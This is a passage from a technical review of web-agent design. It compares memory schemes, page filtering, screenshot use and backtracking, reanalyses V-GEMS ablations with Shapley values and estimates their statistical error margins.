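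Entries in the list are never rewritten, so a deadline recorded there stays. But if the model's summary omits the date, as in "checked the important dates, returned to Home", the date is gone one step later, whereas Avenir-Web would still have the detailed record for a few more steps. The list also keeps growing, although each summary takes only dozens of tokens and a page often takes thousands.

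M² has a second memory that holds tips on searching, navigating and checking results. A model extracted these tips from 55,000 successful runs of other tasks. At the start of a task, the harness finds the five past requests closest in meaning to the new one and gives the agent the tips from those tasks.

Yan and colleagues tested the two memories separately on 12 WebVoyager websites. The standard agent kept all its reasoning and actions, plus its last five screenshots. Each cell gives the success rate and the average number of tokens per task:

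| Memory | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Claude Sonnet 4 | Qwen3-VL-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 72.0%, 121,200 | 80.5%, 128,200 | 57.8%, 215,200 |
| Summaries | 72.9%, 82,900 | 79.7%, 64,500 | 64.9%, 73,200 |
| Tips | 79.8%, 164,900 | 82.7%, 120,700 | 70.1%, 189,100 |
| Both | 84.5%, 84,500 | 86.0%, 78,100 | 74.0%, 92,300 |

For the two Claude models, summaries changed accuracy by less than a point and cut token use by a third to a half. With summaries, Qwen used two thirds fewer tokens and gained 7.1 points, perhaps because it had handled long histories less well than the Claude models. Tips alone raised accuracy more than summaries alone for all three models. The tips came from runs on the same websites as the test, though with different requests, so they might help less on an unfamiliar website.

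Using both memories also raised Qwen's success rate on Online-Mind2Web from 32.0% to 51.6%, but Yan and colleagues didn't test the summaries separately there.

Claude 3.7 took an average of 20.3 steps per task with summaries and 14.6 without them. Yan and colleagues interpret the longer runs as persistence, since an agent with a clear record of its progress is less likely to give up. But an agent would also take more steps if it had to reopen pages because its summaries lacked a detail, and the averages are consistent with both explanations.

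They also removed parts of Qwen's summaries. Without the descriptions of what the pages showed, its success rate fell from 64.9% to 62.3%. Without the record of actions, it fell to 54.7%, below the standard agent's rate. On these tasks, the record of actions mattered more than the page descriptions. The grading may have contributed to this difference, because GPT-4o judged each run from the agent's answer and the last five screenshots, so it often couldn't have checked a fact from an earlier page.

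### Remembering how, not what

The Hierarchical Memory Tree (HMT) also stores experience from earlier tasks, but in a more structured form than M²'s tips. Tan, Gao and Wu (2026), in *Enhancing Web Agents with a Hierarchical Memory Tree*, build it from successful runs. A language model rewrites each request as a general goal, such as "book a flight", and divides the run into stages. It describes what the page should show before and after each stage. It then describes every action in words that could apply to another website, such as "click the 'search' button" instead of "click #btn-123".

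When a new task arrives, the harness looks up similar goals and ranks their stages. The score of a stage g is:

Score(g) = (1 − λ) cos(q, g) + λ match(g, o_t)

The cosine term measures how close the stage is in meaning to a query q, which combines the request with recent actions and the main elements of the page. The other term measures how many words the stage's conditions share with the current page, o_t. Tan and colleagues set λ to 0.3. A planner then picks a stage, and a second component finds the button or link that matches the stored description.

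For Phonetics Forum 2027, the tree might contain a stage for finding a submission deadline, with a click on a link called "Important dates". This would help the agent reach the page but not remember the date three pages later, because the harness adds a run to the tree only after the run succeeds. During the task, HMT's record of the interaction covers only the last six actions.

With GPT-4, HMT completed 38.7% of WebArena tasks, compared with 32.1% for an agent that retrieved steps from an unstructured list. It used 3,120 tokens per step, compared with 11,450 for standard retrieval. On unfamiliar websites, HMT got 39.7% of individual steps right with the general descriptions and 12.4% with the original element identifiers. It completed only 3.2% of whole tasks on those websites.

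Stored experience can also cause a loop. In one run, the agent clicked a confirmation button, which correctly opened a pop-up. The stored condition for finishing the stage was a new address or a page reload. Neither had happened, so the planner treated the click as a failure and repeated it.

### A digest that ends with the page

*Region4Web* describes a memory that lasts for several steps but only on one page. Small models divide the page's accessibility tree into regions, such as a menu or a list of results, and describe each region's purpose and current state. When the agent opens a page, its main model selects the regions that matter for the task. The harness then produces a PageDigest, which shows those regions in full and only the purpose of each of the others.

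While the address stays the same, the harness updates the digest with whatever the agent's actions add, remove or change. When the address changes, the harness builds a new digest from the new page. So when the agent leaves "Important dates", it loses the digest with the deadline and would need one of the other memories to carry the date to "Venue".

A digest can still save much repeated reading. In a collection of human browsing tasks, 78% of consecutive actions took place on the same page, and more than half of the steps within a page left its DOM unchanged. On WebArena, PageDigest shortened the average observation by 43% across four models. It also raised all four models' success rates, though each gain was small (2.3 points on average).

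The agent can call an action named `view_all` if the selected regions lack something it needs, and it did so in 38% of tasks. This is a useful safeguard against bad selection while the page is open, but it can't recover details missing from the summary of a page the agent has already left.

### Filtering before the model reads

Gaur and Lane attribute the problem to how agents observe pages rather than how much they store. In their proposal, Signal-Driven Observation, a separate model call reads the full page and returns a short list of relevant elements. The main model works from the original request, these lists and a record of its actions, but never receives the raw page. It can carry out several planned actions before the page is read again.

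The harness calls for a new reading when it detects any of four events:

- The page's address changes.
- A new control appears, such as a menu or a dialog.
- An action fails.
- The page changes for a reason unrelated to the agent, as when a cookie notice appears.

This would keep old page text from piling up, but the model that selects what is relevant has no information about what the main model will need later. Gaur and Lane acknowledge that if the filter drops something important, the agent must reread the page to recover it. Their definition covers interactive elements, which would leave out a deadline in plain text. In their shopping example, however, the filter also returns a product's name and price.

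A page can also change without any of the four events occurring. If the menu for posters and full papers on "Important dates" only replaced the date inside an existing line of text, the address would stay the same, no new control would appear, and the action would succeed, so the agent would keep using the poster deadline.

Gaur and Lane cite AgentFold, a 2025 web agent, as evidence that context length isn't the main problem. AgentFold hit its limit of 100 turns on about 20% of long tasks with only around 7,000 tokens in its input. But this example also counts against their own explanation, because an agent with so little input had not accumulated much page text, so something else must have gone wrong.

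PageDigest comes close to a test of part of Signal-Driven Observation, since it also filters each page for the task and avoids rebuilding the view at every step. On 165 WebArena tasks, its developers compared it with a filter that picked out single elements instead of whole regions:

| Input to GPT-5.1 | Average observation (tokens) | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Full accessibility tree | 5,410 | 48.5% |
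| Selected elements | 4,013 | 46.1% |
| PageDigest | 3,814 | 53.9% |

The two filters produced observations of similar length, but one scored below the full tree and the other above it. What a filter keeps therefore seems to matter more than how much it removes, although differences of four and nine tasks could be partly chance. P2A's highest scores came from keeping full pages, so its results don't support a rule that less is better either.

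### Old screenshots and new mistakes

Storing screenshots would preserve the "Porto" banner exactly as it appeared, without the need to choose words for a summary. But extra screenshots can make an agent worse at using the current page. *Naive Visual Memory is Not Enough* (2026) tested this on OSWorld, a benchmark of computer tasks, by giving agents screenshots from earlier tasks.

The stored screenshots reduced mistakes about the overall state of the screen but increased two kinds of mistake in acting on it. These were grounding errors, in which the agent picks the wrong place on the screen, and "hidden operation blindness", which presumably means missing an operation that isn't directly visible, such as one inside a closed menu.

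Cropping the stored pictures to the area around the relevant action lowered hidden operation blindness from 78.8% to 60.3% and grounding errors from 36.1% to 32.1%. The full method, AGMem, stores only crops from successful actions and recoveries. It improved success by 33.3% (probably a relative figure) over full screenshots. P2A similarly keeps only the elements that the model inspected, but it stores them as text.

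These pictures came from earlier tasks, so the agent could confuse an old screen with the current one. This is less likely when the pictures come from the same task, which is what Yan and colleagues tested. The standard Qwen agent completed 51.6% of WebVoyager tasks with one past observation, 56.0% with three, 57.8% with five and 52.2% with seven. A few recent pages improved performance, but older ones appeared to reduce it.

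A crop of the banner would be enough to answer the conference question. But the agent would first have to recognise that the banner was worth cropping, and it could then write "Porto, 6–9 September" in a note instead.

### The right memory and the wrong page

An agent can also retrieve the right record and still fail. *PERSONATRAIL* (Yang, Ki and colleagues, 2026) tested agents' memory of earlier browsing sessions with requests such as "Show me the recipe I looked at last Tuesday". The 100 users and their histories were synthetic, but software agents generated the histories by browsing real websites.

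The memory system PACMEM divides a user's browsing history into episodes. For each episode, it stores a title, the time, the page addresses and the actions. It also stores recurring preferences, such as a favourite shop. When a request arrives, the harness finds the entries closest to it in meaning, a language model ranks them, and the highest-ranked entries go into the agent's input.

These are the results for requests to return to something from an earlier session. "Retrieved" is the average share of the correct sessions that the system found, and "reached" is the share of requests for which the agent got back to the right page or pages (in percent):

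| Model | One website: retrieved | Reached | Two or three websites: retrieved | Reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 96.8 | 69.3 | 87.1 | 41.9 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 94.1 | 71.4 | 88.2 | 23.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 96.2 | 68.7 | 88.7 | 52.8 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 76.9 | 49.8 | 85.1 | 11.1 |

On requests that involved several websites, all four models retrieved between 85% and 89% of the right sessions, but their success rates ranged from 11% to 53%, so memory retrieval can't explain much of the difference in success. The agents may have navigated badly, picked the wrong entry from those they received, or stopped after the first website. The retrieval and success figures don't show how often each happened.

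The stored episodes were still necessary. When Yang, Ki and colleagues removed them and kept only the preferences, Gemini 3 Flash's overall success rate on these single- and multi-website requests fell from 62.5% to 28.9%.

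## Testing which repair accounts for the gain

Most experiments on web agents remove one component and measure how much worse the system performs. The result depends on which other components the system has. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) gives an example in which retrieving stored records helps only if a summariser shortens them. Removing retrieval from an agent with a summariser shows how much retrieval helps that agent, but an agent without a summariser might gain nothing from retrieval.

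*BEAP-Agent* has the same limitation. The full agent scored 28.2%, compared with 26.3% without backtracking and 23.6% without the component that tracks its plan. The ablation didn't include a version with both removed, so backtracking could add more or less than 1.9 points to an agent with no tracker.

V-GEMS adds the URL stack, the vision component and the counter to an explorer and a critic. Wang, Wang and colleagues tested all eight ways of including or omitting these components, so their experiment is a rare comparison of a navigation repair with a vision repair in the same agent.

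### Questions written by a model

They used their own benchmark, EverWebQA, which has 680 questions about conference, organisation, education and game websites in Chinese and English. A language model wrote each question and its short factual answer from the content of one page, or of two pages for a multi-source question. For example, if a news page mentioned a student and another page named the student's advisor, the question could ask who advises the student in the news.

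A further model call rejected any question whose answer didn't follow from the pages and tidied the wording of the rest. Because the pipeline is automatic, researchers can generate new questions when the websites change. But EverWebQA defines "hard" more loosely than WebWalkerQA, which bases it on how deep the pages are. The published prompt for EverWebQA specifies hard multi-source questions that need "multi-hop reasoning and comparison", and the model determines which questions qualify.

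A judge model scored each answer 1 or 0, and incomplete answers got 0. The average of these scores is a success rate, as the paper's text calls it. The results table labels it F1, but F1 would have given incomplete answers partial credit.

The comparison included only one outside system, WebWalker, and V-GEMS without its additions appears to be much the same agent. The comparison left out NIS-Agent, which has scored far higher than WebWalker on WebWalkerQA. Beating WebWalker therefore shows that the additions help that design, but it does not show that V-GEMS is among the best agents.

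### Eight versions of one agent

| Components added | All questions | Multi-source, easy | Multi-source, hard | Game sites | Chinese | English |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.32 | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| Counter | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.46 | 0.34 | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| Stack | 0.59 | 0.66 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.64 | 0.48 |
| Stack and counter | 0.59 | 0.67 | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.63 | 0.50 |
| Vision | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.55 | 0.47 | 0.62 | 0.61 |
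| Vision and counter | 0.62 | 0.65 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.62 | 0.60 |
| Vision and stack | 0.64 | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.50 | 0.63 | 0.64 |
| All three | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.57 | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Wang, Wang and colleagues report an overall improvement of 28.7%, which is consistent with the table's averages of 0.50 and 0.65, allowing for rounding. The text also gives a rise from 0.49 to 0.65, which is about 33%, and at least 30% even allowing for rounding. The discrepancy is small and doesn't affect the comparison between components.

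Vision alone added 0.12 and the stack alone added 0.09, but together they added 0.14, well below the 0.21 sum of their separate gains. The two repairs therefore seem to fix many of the same failures.

This is plausible, because an agent that can't see something may look for it elsewhere. *Do LLMs Need to See Everything?* (2026), a study of phone agents, describes a text-only agent that received the title of Chrome's "AI Overview" but not its contents, and kept browsing endlessly. With a screenshot, the agent used the overview in its answer. The text-only run would look like a navigation failure to someone who saw only the record of the agent's actions.

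### Dividing up the gain

When two repairs overlap, the gain measured for each depends on which is added first. Adding the stack raised the overall score by 0.09 for the plain agent but by only 0.02 for an agent that already had vision.

The Shapley value, which comes from game theory, deals with this by averaging over every order in which the components could be added. Researchers had already applied it to agents' planning, reasoning and action modules in *Understanding and Optimizing Agentic Workflows via Shapley value* (2025). With three components there are six orders. For hard multi-source questions, the agent starts at 0.44 and ends at 0.57, and each component adds this much along the way:

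| Order of adding | Vision | Stack | Counter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vision, stack, counter | 0.11 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| Vision, counter, stack | 0.11 | 0.04 | −0.02 |
| Stack, vision, counter | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.00 |
| Stack, counter, vision | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.01 |
| Counter, vision, stack | 0.07 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| Counter, stack, vision | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.02 |
| Average | 0.075 | 0.050 | 0.005 |

Each row adds up to the full gain of 0.13, and so do the averages. The same calculation for every type of question gives:

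| Questions | Vision | Stack | Counter | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-source, easy | 0.058 | 0.023 | 0.018 | 0.10 |
| Single-source, medium | 0.102 | 0.062 | 0.017 | 0.18 |
| Single-source, hard | 0.087 | 0.072 | 0.002 | 0.16 |
| Multi-source, easy | 0.065 | 0.085 | 0.010 | 0.16 |
| Multi-source, medium | 0.078 | 0.073 | −0.002 | 0.15 |
| Multi-source, hard | 0.075 | 0.050 | 0.005 | 0.13 |
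| All | 0.087 | 0.057 | 0.007 | 0.15 |

Wang, Wang and colleagues' scores don't support their claims that the stack accounts for the gain on multi-source questions and that backtracking is "indispensable" for finding information across pages. The stack leads only on the easy multi-source questions, and even there the agent with vision and no stack scored 0.64, against 0.66 for the full system. On the hard ones, where getting lost should matter most, the stack's share is lower than in any other multi-source group.

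An average such as the Shapley value can also hide that a component helps in one setting but not in another. On easy multi-source questions, the stack had a Shapley value of 0.085, but it raised the plain agent's score by 0.16 and lowered the score of the agent with vision by 0.01.

The stack contributed more than vision on game sites, with a Shapley value of 0.112 compared with 0.062. The agent with only the stack scored 0.51 on those sites, while the full system scored 0.50. On Chinese questions, the stack alone matched the full system at 0.64. On English questions, the stack did not help by itself, and vision accounted for 0.130 of the 0.15 gain.

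Wang, Wang and colleagues suggest that English and conference sites have more banners full of information, while Chinese and game sites have deeper hierarchies. They could have checked this by counting the banners and measuring the depth of each site's hierarchy. Without such a check, the pattern could equally come from a few websites that happened to suit one repair.

### Which differences could be chance

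Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats a benchmark's questions as a sample from a much larger set that researchers could have asked. If each of n answers scores 1 or 0 and the average is s, the standard error is:

SE = √( s(1 − s) / n )

With 120 hard multi-source questions and a score of 0.57, this gives 0.045. The 95% margin on that one score is therefore almost 0.09 either way. (If the scores were really F1 values, with partial credit, the formula would tend to overstate the error.)

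To compare two versions, the simplest method combines their standard errors:

SE_difference = √( SE_A² + SE_B² )

The overall rise from 0.50 to 0.65 on 680 questions has a margin of error of about 0.05. The gain of 0.15 is three times that, so chance in the choice of questions is unlikely to explain it.

The real margin is probably wider, because questions about the same website are not independent. If an agent can't use a site's menu, it may fail every question about that site. When Miller allowed for groups of related questions in three benchmarks, the standard errors grew by factors of 1.1, 1.9 and 3.1. V-GEMS's overall gain would still exceed a margin widened by either of the first two factors. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Messing's finding that typical evaluation pipelines report standard errors 40% to 60% too small. Correcting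 for a 60% understatement would multiply the margin by 2.5, to 0.13, which is still below the gain.

Vision's lead over the stack is much less secure. With three components, the difference between two Shapley values reduces to four scores. On hard multi-source questions it is:

½ (0.55 − 0.51) + ½ (0.53 − 0.52) = 0.025

The first pair compares the two repairs alone, and the second compares them with the counter present. If we treat these scores as independent, the margin of error for each comparison is about 0.09. For the stack's lead of 0.020 on the easy multi-source questions, it is about 0.10 if that group has 80 questions, as in WebWalkerQA. So the table contradicts the claim that the stack matters most for multi-source questions, but it can't establish that vision matters more.

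Over all 680 questions, vision leads by 0.030, with a margin of error of about 0.037. Comparing the versions question by question might settle whether this lead is real. The researchers could do this because every version answered the same questions, and it would remove much of the variation caused by differences in difficulty between questions. If the versions' scores had a correlation of 0.5, the margin would shrink to about 0.026, just below vision's lead. The comparison requires the result for each question, and it would still have to account for questions that share a website.

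### The same agent on another day

An agent's score also varies between runs with the same setup, because models generate text partly at random and a small early difference can change the rest of the run. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran coding agents ten times each on the same 500 programming tasks. An agent's best and worst runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Setting the model's sampling temperature to zero, which should make its output repeatable, didn't remove the variation.

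They also calculated how many runs of each agent researchers need for an 80% chance of detecting a real improvement. With the median amount of variation they found, the numbers are:

| Real improvement | Runs of each agent |
|---|---|
| 1 point | 36 |
| 2 points | 9 |
| 5 points | 2 |
| 10 points | 1 |

By this standard, one run could detect V-GEMS's overall gain, but detecting the 0.007 average gain from its counter would take more than 36 runs of each version. These figures account for variation between repeated runs on fixed tasks, but not for variation from the choice of questions, and web agents may vary more than coding agents. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on business web applications, Opus and Qwen each scored 0.80 in their best attempt at an expense claim, but Qwen did not reach that score reliably.

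*More Is Not Always Better* (Liu, 2026) shows that testing every combination of components can give unreliable results when each combination is run only once. Liu tested all 32 combinations of planning, tool use, memory, structured reasoning and reflection. One test used Llama 3.1 8B on 100 HotpotQA questions, which require facts from several Wikipedia articles. The combination with everything but memory came third in a single run, with an F1 of 0.254. Over ten repeats it averaged 0.170, the lowest of the eleven combinations for which Liu lists repeated results.

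The broader finding held up better over the ten repeats, with tool use alone averaging 0.233 and all five components together averaging 0.177. Ranking V-GEMS's eight versions by differences of 0.01 or 0.02 relies on the kind of comparison that failed in Liu's experiment.

### What else changed with vision

More questions and runs would reduce the noise, but they wouldn't show why vision helped. Switching on the vision component in V-GEMS gives the agent screenshots, a second model to interpret them, and extra computation on the pages where it uses that model. If the second model is better at reading web pages, the agent could improve even on pages with no useful pictures.

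Liu's experiment has a similar problem. The tool-use component included the instruction for submitting an answer, so agents without that component also lacked the normal way to finish. This is partly why tool use received 70% of the credit.

EverWebQA's published prompts give reason to doubt that V-GEMS gained mainly by reading text in images. The prompts for writing and checking questions insert the page's content, require the answer to come from it, and don't mention images. If that content was plain text, the answers were in the text too, and a question like the one about Porto could not have entered the benchmark. Vision could still help the agent read a badly extracted table or navigate a crowded menu, which would make vision partly a navigation repair.

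Yuan, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *WebForge*, provide a comparison that V-GEMS lacks. They tested two models on 934 generated tasks, first with the DOM and a screenshot, then with the DOM alone (success rates in percent):

| Model and input | All tasks | Easiest level | Middle level | Hardest level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro, DOM and screenshot | 75.9 | 86.4 | 82.1 | 58.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, DOM only | 59.2 | 80.1 | 61.8 | 34.8 |
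| Gemini 3 Flash, DOM and screenshot | 67.1 | 82.4 | 73.5 | 44.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, DOM only | 51.2 | 78.7 | 50.9 | 23.2 |

The model stays the same, so a better second model can't explain the gains of about 16 points. The screenshots helped, especially on the harder tasks. Without them, Gemini 3 Pro's score fell from 79.4% to 57.5% on finding and analysing information, the kind of task closest to EverWebQA's.

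The size of the gain won't carry over directly to other tasks, though. WebForge's designers varied the visual complexity of its tasks and added pop-ups and cookie notices to the sites. On the phone tasks in *Do LLMs Need to See Everything?*, adding screenshots raised success only marginally. WebForge also has no version with a backtracking tool, so its results don't show whether such a tool would have recovered some of the same failures.

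### Separating the causes

No other research group appears to have published a rerun of the V-GEMS ablation. *Mango* (2026) tests another navigation method on WebWalkerQA, but compares it with WebWalker and AgentOccam rather than V-GEMS. *RunAgent SuperBrowser* (2026) outlines tests that remove the system's components one at a time while keeping the model, the level of vision and the budgets fixed, but leaves them to future work. It reports how the full system behaved on one successful task.

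A test that separated the causes would change one thing at a time in how the agent reads a page:

| How the agent reads pages | What the change from the row above tests |
|---|---|
| A text model gets the text | (starting point) |
| The VLM gets the text | The second model |
| The VLM gets the text and a screenshot of every page | The screenshots |
| The VLM gets screenshots only where the Understanding Score is low | Selective use of screenshots |
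| The VLM gets screenshots of equally many pages, chosen at random | Whether the score picks the right pages |

The navigation repair also needs a finer comparison. Testing a version of the agent that sees the stack's addresses as a plain list, but cannot use the stack to go back, would separate the benefit of knowing the route from the benefit of being able to return. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* similarly recommends testing an agent's memory with at least three versions, not just one with memory and one without.

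Combining the five ways of reading with three kinds of navigation (no record, a plain list and the stack) gives 15 versions. Testing each version four times on 680 questions would take 40,800 runs. All the versions should have the same limits on steps and tokens, or the researchers should report how many each version uses. They should also record which questions have an answer visible only in an image and which require the agent to leave a branch. Vision should help mainly on the first kind and the stack on the second. If both helped equally on all questions, something else would be responsible for the gain.

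Even this would leave the hard multi-source questions undecided. Researchers would need about 1,600 such questions instead of 120 to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.025, assuming one run per question and a correlation of 0.5 between versions. Repeated runs reduce that number, but only up to a point. In one of Miller's worked examples, asking each question four times halves the variance, and no number of repeats can remove more than two thirds of it.

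Even a much smaller experiment would be informative. It needs only the first two rows of the table, both without the stack. The second row is V-GEMS's own VLM with the images withheld. If that version scored close to 0.62, most of the gain credited to vision would be due to the model instead.
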